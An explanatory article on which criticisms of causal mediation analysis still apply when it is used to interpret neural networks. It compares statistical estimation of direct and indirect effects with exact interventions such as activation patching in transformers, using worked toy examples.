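# Which criticisms of mediation analysis apply to neural networks with exact interventions

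## Mediation analysis and how it is carried out inside a neural network

Mediation analysis is a family of methods for dividing a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. After finding that a treatment works, psychologists and epidemiologists use it to study how. Around 2020, researchers began using it to study the inner workings of neural networks. In this setting, the cause is the network's input, and the intermediate variable is an activation, one of the numbers the network computes between input and output.

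Critics in the fields where mediation analysis began have long objected to it. Much of their criticism depends on the fact that nobody can give a patient a drug, record what happens, then return the patient to the same starting state and try again without it. A researcher can rerun a neural network from the same starting state and change a single activation on the second run. Some of the criticisms should therefore be weaker for neural networks, but it is not obvious which, because only some of them were about missing data.

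### Treatment, mediator and outcome

Suppose a school runs a short college preparation programme, and students who take it end up readier for college than students who do not. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, use this case to ask how much of the benefit comes from making students more self-aware. The programme is the treatment, readiness for college is the outcome, and self-awareness is the mediator, the variable through which part of the effect passes. The part that passes through self-awareness is the indirect effect, and the rest, such as the effect of teaching students how to study, is the direct effect.

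Psychologists long estimated direct and indirect effects with regressions, following a procedure that Reuben Baron and David Kenny published in 1986. The analyst first regresses the outcome on the treatment to check that there is an effect to explain. The analyst then regresses the mediator on the treatment, which gives a coefficient p, the change in self-awareness that goes with the programme. Finally, the analyst regresses the outcome on both the treatment and the mediator, which gives a coefficient q for the mediator and a coefficient c for the treatment. The indirect effect is p × q, and the direct effect is c. For example, if the programme adds 4 points of self-awareness, each point goes with half a point of readiness, and c is 3, then the indirect effect is 2, the direct effect is 3 and the total effect is 5. In linear models, the indirect effect also equals the drop in the treatment's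 coefficient when the mediator is added to the regression, here from 5 to 3.

The weakness of the recipe is that p × q describes a pair of fitted equations. Nguyen and colleagues point out that effects of this kind do not exist apart from the models, so changing the model also changes what "indirect effect" refers to. If self-awareness helps students who took the programme more than students who did not, there is no single q to multiply by. For the product to equal a causal effect, nothing unmeasured can influence two of the three variables at once (confounding), treatment and mediator must not interact, and the outcome must be linear in the mediator. The effect of treatment on mediator and the effect of mediator on outcome must also be unrelated across people, unless one of them is the same for everybody. Researchers have been slow to adopt the causal approach that came after Baron and Kenny's.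 Nguyen and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of articles with a mediation analysis in leading psychology and psychiatry journals from 2013 to 2018 used it.

### Effects defined by what would have happened

The causal approach starts from outcomes and leaves the choice of model for later. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) laid its foundations. The treatment is a, and the reference condition, here no programme, is a'. Y(a) and Y(a') are the outcomes under these two conditions, and M(a) and M(a') are the corresponding values of the mediator. The total effect is Y(a) − Y(a').

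Splitting the total effect requires Y(a, M(a')), the outcome under treatment with the mediator fixed at the value it takes in the reference condition. In the school example, this is the readiness of a student who takes the programme but whose self-awareness stays where it would have been without the programme. No such student can be measured, which has led to a long dispute about counterfactuals that combine two conditions, but the quantity is precisely defined. The pure direct effect is Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a'), the effect of changing everything except the mediator.

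Indirect effects were harder to define than direct effects. Holding the mediator fixed blocks the indirect route, but no variable can be held fixed to block the direct route. Pearl instead kept the treatment at its reference value, a', and changed only the mediator, setting it to the value it would have under treatment a. The student does not take the programme, but somehow acquires the self-awareness it would have given. The resulting change in the outcome is the pure indirect effect, Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a').

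The indirect effect can also be measured by giving the student the programme, undoing only the change in self-awareness, and seeing how much of the benefit disappears. This is the total indirect effect, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')). It equals the pure indirect effect in a linear model without interaction, but the two differ whenever the mediator's influence depends on what else the treatment has changed. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, treated the difference as a separate component called the mediated interaction, the part of the effect that requires changes in both the mediator and whatever else the treatment affects. The total effect is then the sum of the pure indirect effect, the pure direct effect and the mediated interaction.

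*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates certain proteins in the body, and the drug and proteins then attack the disease together. The drug does nothing without the activated proteins, so the pure direct effect is zero, and the activated proteins do nothing without the drug, so the pure indirect effect is also zero. The patient still recovers, and the entire recovery is due to mediated interaction.

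In all of these effects, the mediator takes the value it would have had for that individual under one condition or the other. The controlled direct effect instead fixes the mediator at a single chosen value for everybody. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect when aspirin is held at this patient's untreated level, which is none, but it does have one when aspirin is fixed at some positive dose.

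### The same effects in a transformer

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this framework to language models. A language model receives a text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The models discussed here are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token and its position. Every layer adds something to this vector. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used very often in this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total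 of 144 heads.

An attention head adds its own vector to the residual stream and leaves what was already there in place. Whichever head a researcher picks as the mediator, information about the input therefore also flows around it, through the stream itself and through the other heads in its layer. These routes form the head's bypass and correspond to the direct route in the school example.

In a neural network, the treatment is a choice between a main input a and a reference input a', which interpretability researchers call the clean and corrupted inputs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the main input and "The Colosseum is in" as the reference. The mediator is the activation of some component, and the outcome is a number computed from the model's output. A common choice is the logit difference, which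 in this example is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

What makes the network unlike the school is exact intervention. A researcher can set a chosen activation to a chosen value and recompute everything downstream of it, with the weights (the network's learned parameters) and all else unchanged. Activation patching is the version of this in which the new value comes from another run of the same network. Four forward passes, each a single computation from input to output, then supply everything that the definitions call for:

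1. Run the main input. Record Y(a) and save the activation M(a).
2. Run the reference input. Record Y(a') and save M(a').
3. Run the reference input again with M(a) patched in, which gives Y(a', M(a)). This is denoising.
4. Run the main input again with M(a') patched in, which gives Y(a, M(a')). This is noising.

Subtracting the output of one pass from that of another then gives each effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that denoising yields the pure indirect effect and noising yields the total indirect effect. Every component uses the same first two passes, so surveying all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 290 passes for each pair of inputs.

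Vig and colleagues point out that neural networks do not have the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that one can never observe the same person both with and without the treatment. A network can be run on the same input with and without any intervention. In their running example, the input is "The nurse said that", and GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They measure effects as relative changes rather than differences, so the total effect is about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of a component, they keep the sentence about the nurse and give that one component the activation it has in the sentence about the man. In a related test, in which the sentences differed only in a pronoun, patching ten well-chosen heads of GPT-2 small had as much effect as patching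 all 144.

### A toy network with two paths

A network small enough to solve by hand makes the definitions easier to keep apart. Its input is a single number, 1 for the main input and 0 for the reference. The mediator M copies the input, and so does the bypass B. The output combines them:

M = a, B = a, Y = αM + βB + γMB

Here α is what the mediator contributes alone, β is what the bypass contributes alone, and γ is what they add only when both are on. On the main input, M and B are both 1, so Y(a) = α + β + γ. On the reference input, both are 0, and so is the output. Denoising switches on only M, so the output is α, while noising switches off only M, so the output is β.

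| Effect | Formula | Toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(a) − Y(a') | α + β + γ |
| Pure indirect effect (from denoising) | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | α |
| Total indirect effect (from noising) | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | α + γ |
| Pure direct effect | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | β |
| Mediated interaction | total indirect effect − pure indirect effect | γ |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses AND and OR gates to warn against treating noising and denoising as interchangeable. When α and β are 0 and γ is 1, the network is an AND gate, as in Pearl and Mackenzie's drug example, and the output is on only when M and B are both on. Denoising M then has no effect, while noising it destroys the whole output. When α and β are 1 and γ is −1, the network is an OR gate, and either path is enough to turn the output on. Denoising M then restores the whole output,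 while noising it changes nothing because B still carries the signal. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would dismiss M in one of the gates.

Denoising and noising are still the same operation in one sense, because exchanging the main and reference inputs turns denoising into noising with the sign reversed. This is why Pearl's theorem on how the effects add up refers to both the transition from a' to a and the reverse transition. When γ is 0, the effect is the same size in both directions.

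### One name for two quantities

Researchers use the phrase "natural indirect effect" for both the pure and the total indirect effect. Pearl, who introduced it, keeps the treatment at its reference value, so his natural indirect effect is the pure one, α in the toy network. Vig and colleagues follow him. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the phrase for the total indirect effect, α + γ. They note the discrepancy in a footnote and say they chose this usage because noising is the more common procedure in practice.

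The statistical literature also uses "natural indirect effect" inconsistently. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) equates it with Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect and says Pearl adopted the same definition, but the formula in Pearl's paper is for the pure indirect effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by using the names "pure natural" and "total natural" indirect effect. Because "natural" alone doesn't identify which effect is meant, it is safest to check the formula to see which input the rest of the network received.

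The pure and total indirect effects are sometimes close, but not on the well-known task of indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the outcome is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit, a subset of components said to perform the task, made up of 26 attention heads. Its reference inputs used the same sentence patterns with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of the larger GPT-2 medium on this task by pure and by total indirect effect, the rank correlation between the two lists was only 0.15, so confusing the two effects would give a reader quite a different picture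 of which heads matter.

### Three kinds of criticism

Nguyen and colleagues divide causal mediation analysis into defining an effect, establishing whether it can be determined from the available data (identification), and estimating it. Sorting the criticisms in a similar way is useful because exact intervention affects some more than others.

Many critics object that direct and indirect effects cannot be learned from the data. Robins and Greenland showed that randomising the treatment is not enough to separate them, even in a crossover trial, where each participant goes through both conditions in turn. If treatment and mediator interact, also randomising an intervention that blocks the mediator's effect is still not enough. They also showed that adjusting for the mediator in a regression, then the usual way to estimate a direct effect, can give a biased answer. Confounding is another objection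 of this kind. The network has its clearest advantage on these objections because, for one component and one pair of inputs, the four passes produce the effects themselves, so they don't have to be inferred.

Other critics say that the quantity is ill-defined or ambiguous, which more data would not fix. Someone who knows α, β and γ precisely still has to decide whether "the effect through M" means α or α + γ. The dispute over Y(a, M(a')) is partly about what can be learned, because no trial can produce the combined state, and partly about the quantity itself. Some critics doubt that the combined state describes anything worth knowing, and a network's ability to produce it on demand does not obviously answer them.

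One can also accept that an effect is well defined and correctly measured but object to the statistic used to summarize it. This is usually the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Zhang and Nanda's standard score for patching has this form, because it divides the effect of denoising by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If α is 2, β is −1.9 and γ is 0 in the toy network, the indirect effect is 2 and the total effect is 0.1, so the proportion mediated is 2,000%. The problem comes from the division, so it affects neural networks as well as studies of patients.

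## Unmeasured confounding, measurement error and time order

Suppose the school from the earlier example assigns students to the college preparation programme by coin flip. The students who take it are then comparable, on average, to those who do not, so the difference in readiness between the two groups is an unbiased estimate of the total effect. But self-awareness, the mediator, is not randomised. It depends partly on the programme and partly on other characteristics of the student, some of which, such as a liking for study, also affect readiness for college. Randomising the treatment does not stop these characteristics from confounding the relationship between the mediator and the outcome.

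### A mediator that does nothing

Let A be the randomised treatment, U an unmeasured trait, and e a further influence on the mediator that has no bearing on the outcome. U and e are independent of A and of each other, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The mediator and the outcome are

M = A + U + e, Y = A + U

M does not appear in the equation for Y, so changing M would not change Y. The true indirect effect is 0, and the treatment's whole effect of 1 is direct.

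Baron and Kenny's procedure gives a different answer. Regressing M on A correctly gives p = 1. Regressing Y on both A and M then estimates q from the variation that A does not explain, which is U + e in the mediator and U in the outcome. The covariance of the two is 1 and the variance of U + e is 2, so q = 1/2. The estimated indirect effect, p × q, is 0.5, and so is the estimated direct effect. Half of the effect therefore appears to pass through M, even though M has no effect on Y. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but does not remove this bias.

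The estimated direct effect is wrong, even though a coin flip decided the treatment, because holding M fixed makes the treated and untreated groups differ in U. Among people with M = 2, the treated must have U + e = 1. On average half of that is U, so their expected outcome is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The untreated must have U + e = 2, so their expected outcome is 0 + 1 = 1. The difference is 0.5, but the true direct effect is 1.

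Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains this with two calculus students. Alexa's class was randomly assigned weekly quizzes and Siri's was not, yet both studied for 28 hours. Siri studied as much without quizzes to push her, so she probably likes mathematics more and is likely to do better on the exam. Once study hours are held equal, having had quizzes therefore predicts a lower exam score. Simonsohn also simulates a mediator that carries none of the effect and finds that the regression attributes 100% of the effect to it. The example above also reaches 100% if e is removed, because q then rises to 1.

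Bullock and Green (2021) write in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* that statisticians have criticised conventional mediation analysis for decades, and that psychologists have largely ignored them. Leading journals in social or personality psychology rarely publish an issue without a mediation analysis.

The size of the problem in real data is hard to know because U is unmeasured, but different assumptions can give very different answers. *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (Chetty and Imai, 2025) discusses a study in Taiwan of how having a boy as the second child affects a first-born daughter's chance of entering university. A brother may take resources away from her (the direct effect), but families with a boy as the second child also tend to be smaller, which leaves more for her (the indirect effect). An analysis that assumes no unmeasured confounding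 between family size and admission gives an indirect effect of 0.22 percentage points and a direct effect of about zero. Another analysis, which uses twin births as a natural experiment that changes family size, gives an indirect effect of 2.24 points and a direct effect of about −2 points. The total effect is 0.2 points in both. The twin analysis has a wide margin of error and assumes that twins affect a sister's admission only through family size, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

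### Randomising the mediator as well

One remedy is to randomise the mediator too. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, consider this a step in the right direction but argue that some threats to mediation analysis remain even in experiments. One practical difficulty is that nobody can set a student's self-awareness to a chosen level. A school can offer a workshop that encourages self-awareness, but the workshop may also raise motivation, and then the experiment has changed two mediators.

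But if researchers could set the mediator perfectly, they could use what Chetty and Imai call the parallel design. In one half of the sample, they randomise only the treatment and record the mediator and the outcome. In the other half, they randomise both the treatment and the mediator and record the outcome. The second half gives the average outcome for every combination of treatment and mediator values, and therefore the controlled direct effect. In the example above, it would also show that M has no effect on the outcome.

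Natural effects, which use the mediator value each individual would have had under a given treatment, still cannot be determined. For example, a population might consist of two equally large groups. In the first, treatment raises the mediator by 3 and each unit of the mediator lowers the outcome by 1. In the second, treatment lowers the mediator by 1 and each unit of the mediator raises the outcome by 3. The average effect of treatment on the mediator is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and the average effect of the mediator on the outcome is (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. The product of these averages is 1, but the indirect effect is −3 for every person.

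The parallel design identifies the average mediator response and the average outcome response, but not how the two are paired within people, because both are never observed in the same person. Chetty and Imai report that without further assumptions, the range of natural effects compatible with the design's data always includes zero. Researchers usually identify the natural effects by assuming cross-world independence, which rules out a link between a person's two responses.

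Bullock and Green propose a different experiment, implicit-mediation analysis, in which researchers add or remove features of the treatment that should affect some mediators and not others. The school might run the programme with and without its sessions on self-awareness and compare the results. Researchers don't have to set the mediator, but they need assumptions about what each feature changes. Chetty and Imai point out that without these assumptions, the effects of treatment on the mediator and the outcome do not determine even the sign of the indirect effect. Suppose everybody in the two-group population also has a direct effect of 5. On average, treatment then raises the mediator by 1 and the outcome by 2, but the indirect effect is still −3.

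The crossover design that Chetty and Imai describe does recover natural effects. Researchers first observe a person's mediator and outcome under one treatment, a'. They then give the same person the other treatment, a, while holding the mediator at its recorded value. This yields Y(a, M(a')) for that person, provided nothing carries over from the first step, which is hard to guarantee with people.

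### Error in the mediator and unknown order

Two further criticisms concern how and when researchers measure the mediator. The example shows both, because its equations imply M = Y + e, which allows other explanations of the same data.

In one of these accounts, the mediator carries the whole effect but the researcher measures it badly. The true mediator is A + U, the outcome equals the true mediator, and the recorded mediator M is the true mediator plus a random error e. A questionnaire about self-awareness would produce errors like this. The error biases the estimate of q towards zero, here from 1 to 1/2, so the analysis reports part of the indirect effect as a direct effect that does not exist. In another account, treatment improves the outcome, and the outcome then changes the mediator. For example, students may become more self-aware because they find themselves ready for college.

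| What produced the data | True indirect effect | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|
| U affects both M and Y, and M does nothing | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y affects M | 0 | 0.5 |
| The true mediator carries the whole effect, and M records it with error | 1 | 0.5 |

The data are identical in all three rows, so no statistical test on A, M and Y can distinguish the three cases. The regression estimate is too high in the first two and too low in the third.

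Reversed order is a particular worry in cross-sectional data, where researchers measure everything at one time. Maxwell and Cole (2007), in *Bias in Cross-Sectional Analyses of Longitudinal Mediation*, showed that cross-sectional estimates can be biased even when researchers have the direction right. They took processes that unfold over time, in which the mediator carries the whole effect, and worked out what a cross-sectional analysis would estimate. The direct effect, the indirect effect and the proportion mediated were all often badly wrong, partly because the analysis relates the outcome to the mediator's current value, when the outcome depends on an earlier value of the mediator and on its own past.

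Meule, a psychologist at the University of Salzburg, notes that repeated measurements or experimental manipulation give much stronger evidence of causal direction. Neither is standard practice. Of 206 articles with mediation analyses in leading psychology and psychiatry journals from 2013 to 2018, only about 20% had treatment, mediator and outcome in full temporal order.

### Setting an activation directly

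These obstacles are absent in neural networks, each for a different reason. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a causal model whose graph is the graph of its computations. The paper describes this situation as almost the opposite of ordinary causal analysis, because researchers know the causal model completely, down to single parameters, can read every variable at once and can intervene as often as they like. However, the variables have no obvious meaning.

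Setting an activation removes confounding because the activation no longer depends on earlier layers. Normally, those layers are common causes of the mediator and the outcome. They affect an attention head's output, and they also affect the model's output through paths that bypass the head. When a researcher overwrites the head's output, the earlier layers keep their values for that prompt and influence the model's output through those paths as before. Any change in the model's output must then come from the head's new value.

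In a study of people, common causes like these would be a worse problem than the unmeasured trait U, because the treatment affects them. In a transformer, the input determines what the earlier layers compute. Chetty and Imai show that when treatment affects a common cause of mediator and outcome, researchers cannot identify natural effects from ordinary data, even if they measure that cause perfectly, unless they assume that treatment and mediator do not interact. Almost every component beyond the first layer of a transformer shares such a cause with the output, so the network's advantage depends heavily on the ability to intervene.

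A small network can reproduce the worked example. Let A, U and e be features of the prompt, so that nothing in the network is random, and let the network compute M = A + U + e and Y = A + U as before. Suppose U = 0.7 and e = −0.2 in both the main and reference inputs, which differ only in A, with A = 1 in the main input and A = 0 in the reference input. The main run then gives M = 1.5 and Y = 1.7, and the reference run gives M = 0.5 and Y = 0.7. Denoising copies M = 1.5 into the reference run, and Y stays at 0.7. Noising copies M = 0.5 into the main run, and Y stays at 1.7. The pure and total indirect effects are both exactly 0, and the direct effect is 1. These effects are the same for any values of U and e, so calculating them requires no average over prompts and no assumption about how U is distributed.

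Noising is the crossover design applied to a network, with no carryover because the first run doesn't affect the second. Patching also handles the two-group population. If some prompts had responses of 3 and −1 and others had −1 and 3, patching would give −3 for each prompt, without multiplying averages.

Measurement error does not affect the activation itself, because the number a researcher reads from the network is the same number the later layers receive. The researcher can still mismeasure a concept that the activation supposedly represents, such as the gender of a person in the sentence.

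The order of events is also known. Each layer of a transformer takes the output of earlier layers as input, so the final logits cannot affect an attention head in the same pass. McGrath and colleagues add that masking prevents activations at later positions in the text from influencing those at earlier ones. A reverse arrow like the one in the second row of the table is therefore impossible within a pass. When a model writes a long answer, the tokens it has produced affect later computations, but their order is known from their positions.

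### Full access without intervention

These advantages come from intervening, not just from having access to the activations. Suppose a researcher runs the small network on thousands of prompts, records A, M and Y without error, and then regresses Y on A and M. If U and e vary across the prompts as they do across people, the recorded data have the same distribution as the data on people, and the estimated indirect effect is again 0.5. Knowing that M comes before Y rules out one of the three accounts, and reading M exactly rules out another, but confounding by U remains.

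Vision-language models turn an image into hundreds of visual tokens, which a language model then processes together with the user's question. Many of these tokens are redundant, and dropping them saves computation. *CausalPrune* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by its estimated causal effect on the output, and uses direct and indirect effects through the network's hidden states to decide which tokens to drop at successive layers.

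Zheng and colleagues use Pearl's definitions of the effects but derive them from conditional distributions of the kind a regression estimates. They state that ordinary forward passes are enough, without interventions. This requires them to assume that, among inputs with the same text tokens, the hidden state a visual token would produce under one condition is independent of how the output would respond under another. They justify this assumption by saying that the text tokens block all confounding and that the noise terms in the model's equations are independent.

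The first ground fails on Zheng and colleagues' own causal graph. All visual tokens come from the same image, so a token is correlated with its neighbours, which also affect the output. Adjusting for a variable can block this path through the image only if the variable lies on it. Zheng and colleagues place the text tokens off the path and assume they are independent of the image, so adjusting for them cannot remove the correlation that the image creates. They note that visual tokens generally remain correlated after adjustment for the text.

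The second ground fails because the network is deterministic. The hidden states in Zheng and colleagues' equations have no noise term, so once the text is fixed, a hidden state can vary only because the visual tokens vary. Those tokens also affect the output by other routes. In the worked example, with the text fixed, let A be the visual token under study, U another visual token, and e a third that affects the hidden state M but not the output. The mediator's value under one condition is a' + U + e, and the output under the other is a + U. Both contain U and their covariance is 1, so they are not independent. The formula Zheng and colleagues derive for the indirect effect gives 0.5, while patching gives 0.

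Holding the other visual tokens fixed as well would satisfy the independence condition trivially, since nothing would be left to vary. But to give the indirect effect, the formula requires the average output when the token is absent and the hidden state has the value it takes when the token is present. With everything else fixed, the token fully determines the hidden state, so no ordinary pass produces this combination unless the token has no effect on the hidden state. Otherwise, the only way to obtain it is to set the hidden state directly, as patching does.

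The procedure that Zheng and colleagues run doesn't evaluate these formulas. It ranks tokens by gradient-based scores, so the pruning can work well even if the identification argument is wrong. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping 128 of the 576 visual tokens per image preserves 99.7% of the original performance. The mediation component contributes little to this, since removing it lowers the average benchmark score only from 63.2 to 63.0. A plain gradient score with none of the causal additions reaches 62.0. These scores are evidence that the method keeps useful tokens, but they don't establish that it has measured an indirect effect.

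Zheng and colleagues avoid interventions because they take too much computation. Computing a token's total effect exactly takes two forward passes, one with the token and one without, and repeating this for hundreds of tokens would defeat the purpose of a method meant to save computation. A researcher who studies a model offline can more easily run the extra passes. Covering every attention head of GPT-2 small for one pair of inputs takes only 290 passes and requires no independence assumption.

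## Counterfactuals that combine two inputs

Patching avoids the most disputed assumption in causal mediation analysis, the independence assumption that studies of people usually need to estimate natural effects. They need it because the direct and indirect effects both depend on Y(a, M(a')), the outcome under treatment when the mediator has the value it would take without treatment.

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call this a cross-world counterfactual because it gives the treatment two values at once. To learn a student's M(a'), a school has to keep the student out of the programme and then measure self-awareness. The school can then no longer observe what the same student would have done in the programme from the same starting point. Setting self-awareness directly would not help, because the school would not know which value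 to set for a student who took the programme. Only a crossover trial with no carryover would work, and such trials are rarely possible.

### What cross-world independence assumes

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, write the assumption as

Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a') for every value m,

where ⊥ means that the two quantities are statistically independent. In the school example, a student's self-awareness without the programme must carry no information about how ready the student would be after the programme at any given level of self-awareness.

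With this assumption, a trial that randomises only the treatment can be enough. For a mediator with separate values m, the argument has three steps:

1. E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σ E[Y(a, m) | M(a') = m] × P(M(a') = m)
2. = Σ E[Y(a, m)] × P(M(a') = m)
3. = Σ E[Y | A = a, M = m] × P(M = m | A = a')

Here E is an average over people, P is a probability, and the sums run over all values of m. The first line only sorts people by their untreated mediator value. The second uses cross-world independence to drop the condition M(a') = m. The third replaces counterfactuals with recorded data, which requires that nothing confounds treatment, mediator and outcome in the ordinary sense. The result is Pearl's mediation formula, which takes outcomes from the treated group and the mediator's distribution from the untreated group.

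An example shows how much depends on the second step. Treatment, mediator and outcome are each 0 or 1. Half of the units are "followers", whose outcome under treatment equals the mediator, so Y(1, m) = m. The other half are "reversers", with Y(1, m) = 1 − m. Without treatment, every unit has outcome 0. M(0) is 1 for half of all units, and M(1) is 1 for half of the followers and half of the reversers.

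In a trial, half of the units in each arm have M = 1. Treated units have an average outcome of 1/2 whatever the mediator's value, and untreated units always have an outcome of 0. Randomising the mediator as well gives the same averages. None of these data show which units have M(0) = 1.

Let q be the share of followers with M(0) = 1. The share of reversers with M(0) = 1 is then 1 − q, because the two groups are equal in size and the overall share is one half. Y(1, M(0)) is 1 for followers with M(0) = 1 and for reversers with M(0) = 0. These are a share q of the followers and a share q of the reversers, so the mean of Y(1, M(0)) is q, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

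| q | Mean of Y(1, M(0)) | Pure direct effect | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1/2 |

The trial data and the total effect of 1/2 are the same in every row. The mediation formula always gives 1/2 for the mean of Y(1, M(0)), which is correct only if q is 1/2. In this example, cross-world independence means that q is 1/2.

### Two causal models behind one diagram

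Whether researchers may assume cross-world independence depends partly on how they read a causal diagram. In the simplest diagram, treatment affects the mediator and the outcome, the mediator affects the outcome, and there are no other common causes. Pearl reads this diagram as a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes and its own error term, and the error terms are independent of each other. A person's mediator has the same error term with and without treatment, so the errors are also independent across worlds, which implies cross-world independence.

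Robins's alternative is a weaker model called the "finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph". It assumes independence only between counterfactuals under the same treatment, such as Y(a, m) and M(a). Under Pearl's model the diagram justifies the mediation formula, but under Robins's model the data generally give only a range of possible values. Robins and colleagues conclude that the claim that a diagram is the true causal graph is neither true nor false until the speaker names the model.

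Andrews and Didelez describe a realistic process that satisfies the weaker model but not the stronger one, which defenders of the stronger model have argued is hard to imagine. In their example, the treatment is knee replacement surgery, the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. They suppose that a gene damages knee joints after about age 50 and also impairs healing. Without surgery, the gene slows people down. After surgery, the gene no longer affects walking speed because the joint has been replaced, but it causes worse scars, which lower quality of life.

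The gene affects both M(0) and Y(1, m), so cross-world independence fails. It is not an ordinary confounder, because without surgery it affects quality of life only through walking speed, and with surgery it does not affect walking speed. The same is true of a unit's type, follower or reverser, when q is not 1/2, because the type then affects the mediator only without treatment and the outcome only with treatment.

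Nobody has found a gene with all these properties, though Andrews and Didelez cite evidence that walking speed and scarring each have a genetic component. They calculated the error of the mediation formula for 327,680 combinations of plausible parameter values. The error reached about three residual standard deviations when quality of life was a continuous score, and was at most 0.04 when quality of life was either high or low. An error of 0.04 can still be large relative to the effect. In one case the true direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017.

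Robins and colleagues describe a similar case with two hypothetical river-blindness studies. People's willingness to accept treatment affects who takes the drug in one study, and who takes medicine for its side effects in the other. An analyst who also randomised the drug in both settings would still find no sign of confounding. Such a trial can refute Robins's weaker model, but no experiment on treatment, mediator and outcome can test what Pearl's model adds. Robins and colleagues accept that finding no ordinary confounding would make cross-world independence more probable to a Bayesian, so evidence can give the assumption some support, but it still has to rest on knowledge of the process that produced the data.

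### The recanting witness

Andrews and Didelez designed the knee example to avoid a more common problem, a confounder that the treatment affects. Suppose the college preparation programme changes study habits, L, which then affect both self-awareness and readiness. In full, the combined outcome is Y(a, L(a), M(a', L(a'))). The student must have the study habits they would have with the programme where those habits affect readiness directly, and the study habits they would have without it where those habits affect self-awareness.

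Avin, Shpitser and Pearl named such a variable a recanting witness in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005). It takes the value L(a) along one path and L(a') along another, like a witness who takes back an earlier account. Measuring L does not solve the problem, because we can observe only one of these values for each student. The two are usually related, since the student's background influences both. Natural effects are therefore not identified in general, even under Pearl's stronger model. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (Liu, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes such confounders as pervasive in scientific applications.

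The effects can still be calculated if all the equations are linear, without interactions, because L(a) and L(a') then differ by the same amount for everybody. Andrews and Didelez report a more general result from Robins and Richardson, which requires only that L(a) be a fixed function of L(a'). The problem with the witness is therefore that we don't know which value of L(a) occurs with which value of L(a').

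Lai, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects*, attribute failures of cross-world independence to mediators missing from the model. They recommend including enough mediators, much as researchers adjust for enough confounders. In the knee example, the missing mediator is scarring, but including it would not be enough because the gene would still link scarring after surgery to walking speed without surgery.

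Including more mediators also raises the question of how to divide the effect among the routes through them. A path-specific effect is the effect that travels along a chosen set of routes. With p mediators in sequence there are 2^p routes, and separating them all requires one mediator to take different values on different routes. Lai and colleagues show that this requires the stronger assumption that a mediator's own values under two treatments are independent of each other. That is hard to believe, because both are values of the same variable in the same person.

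### Substitutes for natural effects

One can avoid these assumptions by reporting a range. In the worked example, half of the units have M(0) = 1 and half have Y(1, 1) = 1. These two halves could coincide or have no unit in common, so between none and half of all units have both. The same is true of M(0) = 0 and Y(1, 0) = 1. Adding the two ranges gives bounds of 0 and 1 for the mean of Y(1, M(0)). A larger sample would not narrow these bounds, because they come from what the trial cannot observe. In the knee example with a true direct effect of −0.055, the bounds on that effect run from −0.424 to 0.566.

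Interventional effects replace a person's own M(a') with G(a'), a random draw from the mediator values that similar people have without treatment. The interventional indirect effect is the mean of Y(a, G(a)) minus the mean of Y(a, G(a')). Researchers can estimate it without assuming cross-world independence, even when there is a recanting witness, if they measure the witness and all other confounders. Andrews and Didelez note that interventional direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect.

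Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, argues that randomized interventional indirect effects may not measure mediation either. He proposes a sharp null criterion: an indirect effect should be zero if no individual's outcome would change when their mediator moved between its treated and untreated values. Natural indirect effects satisfy this criterion automatically.

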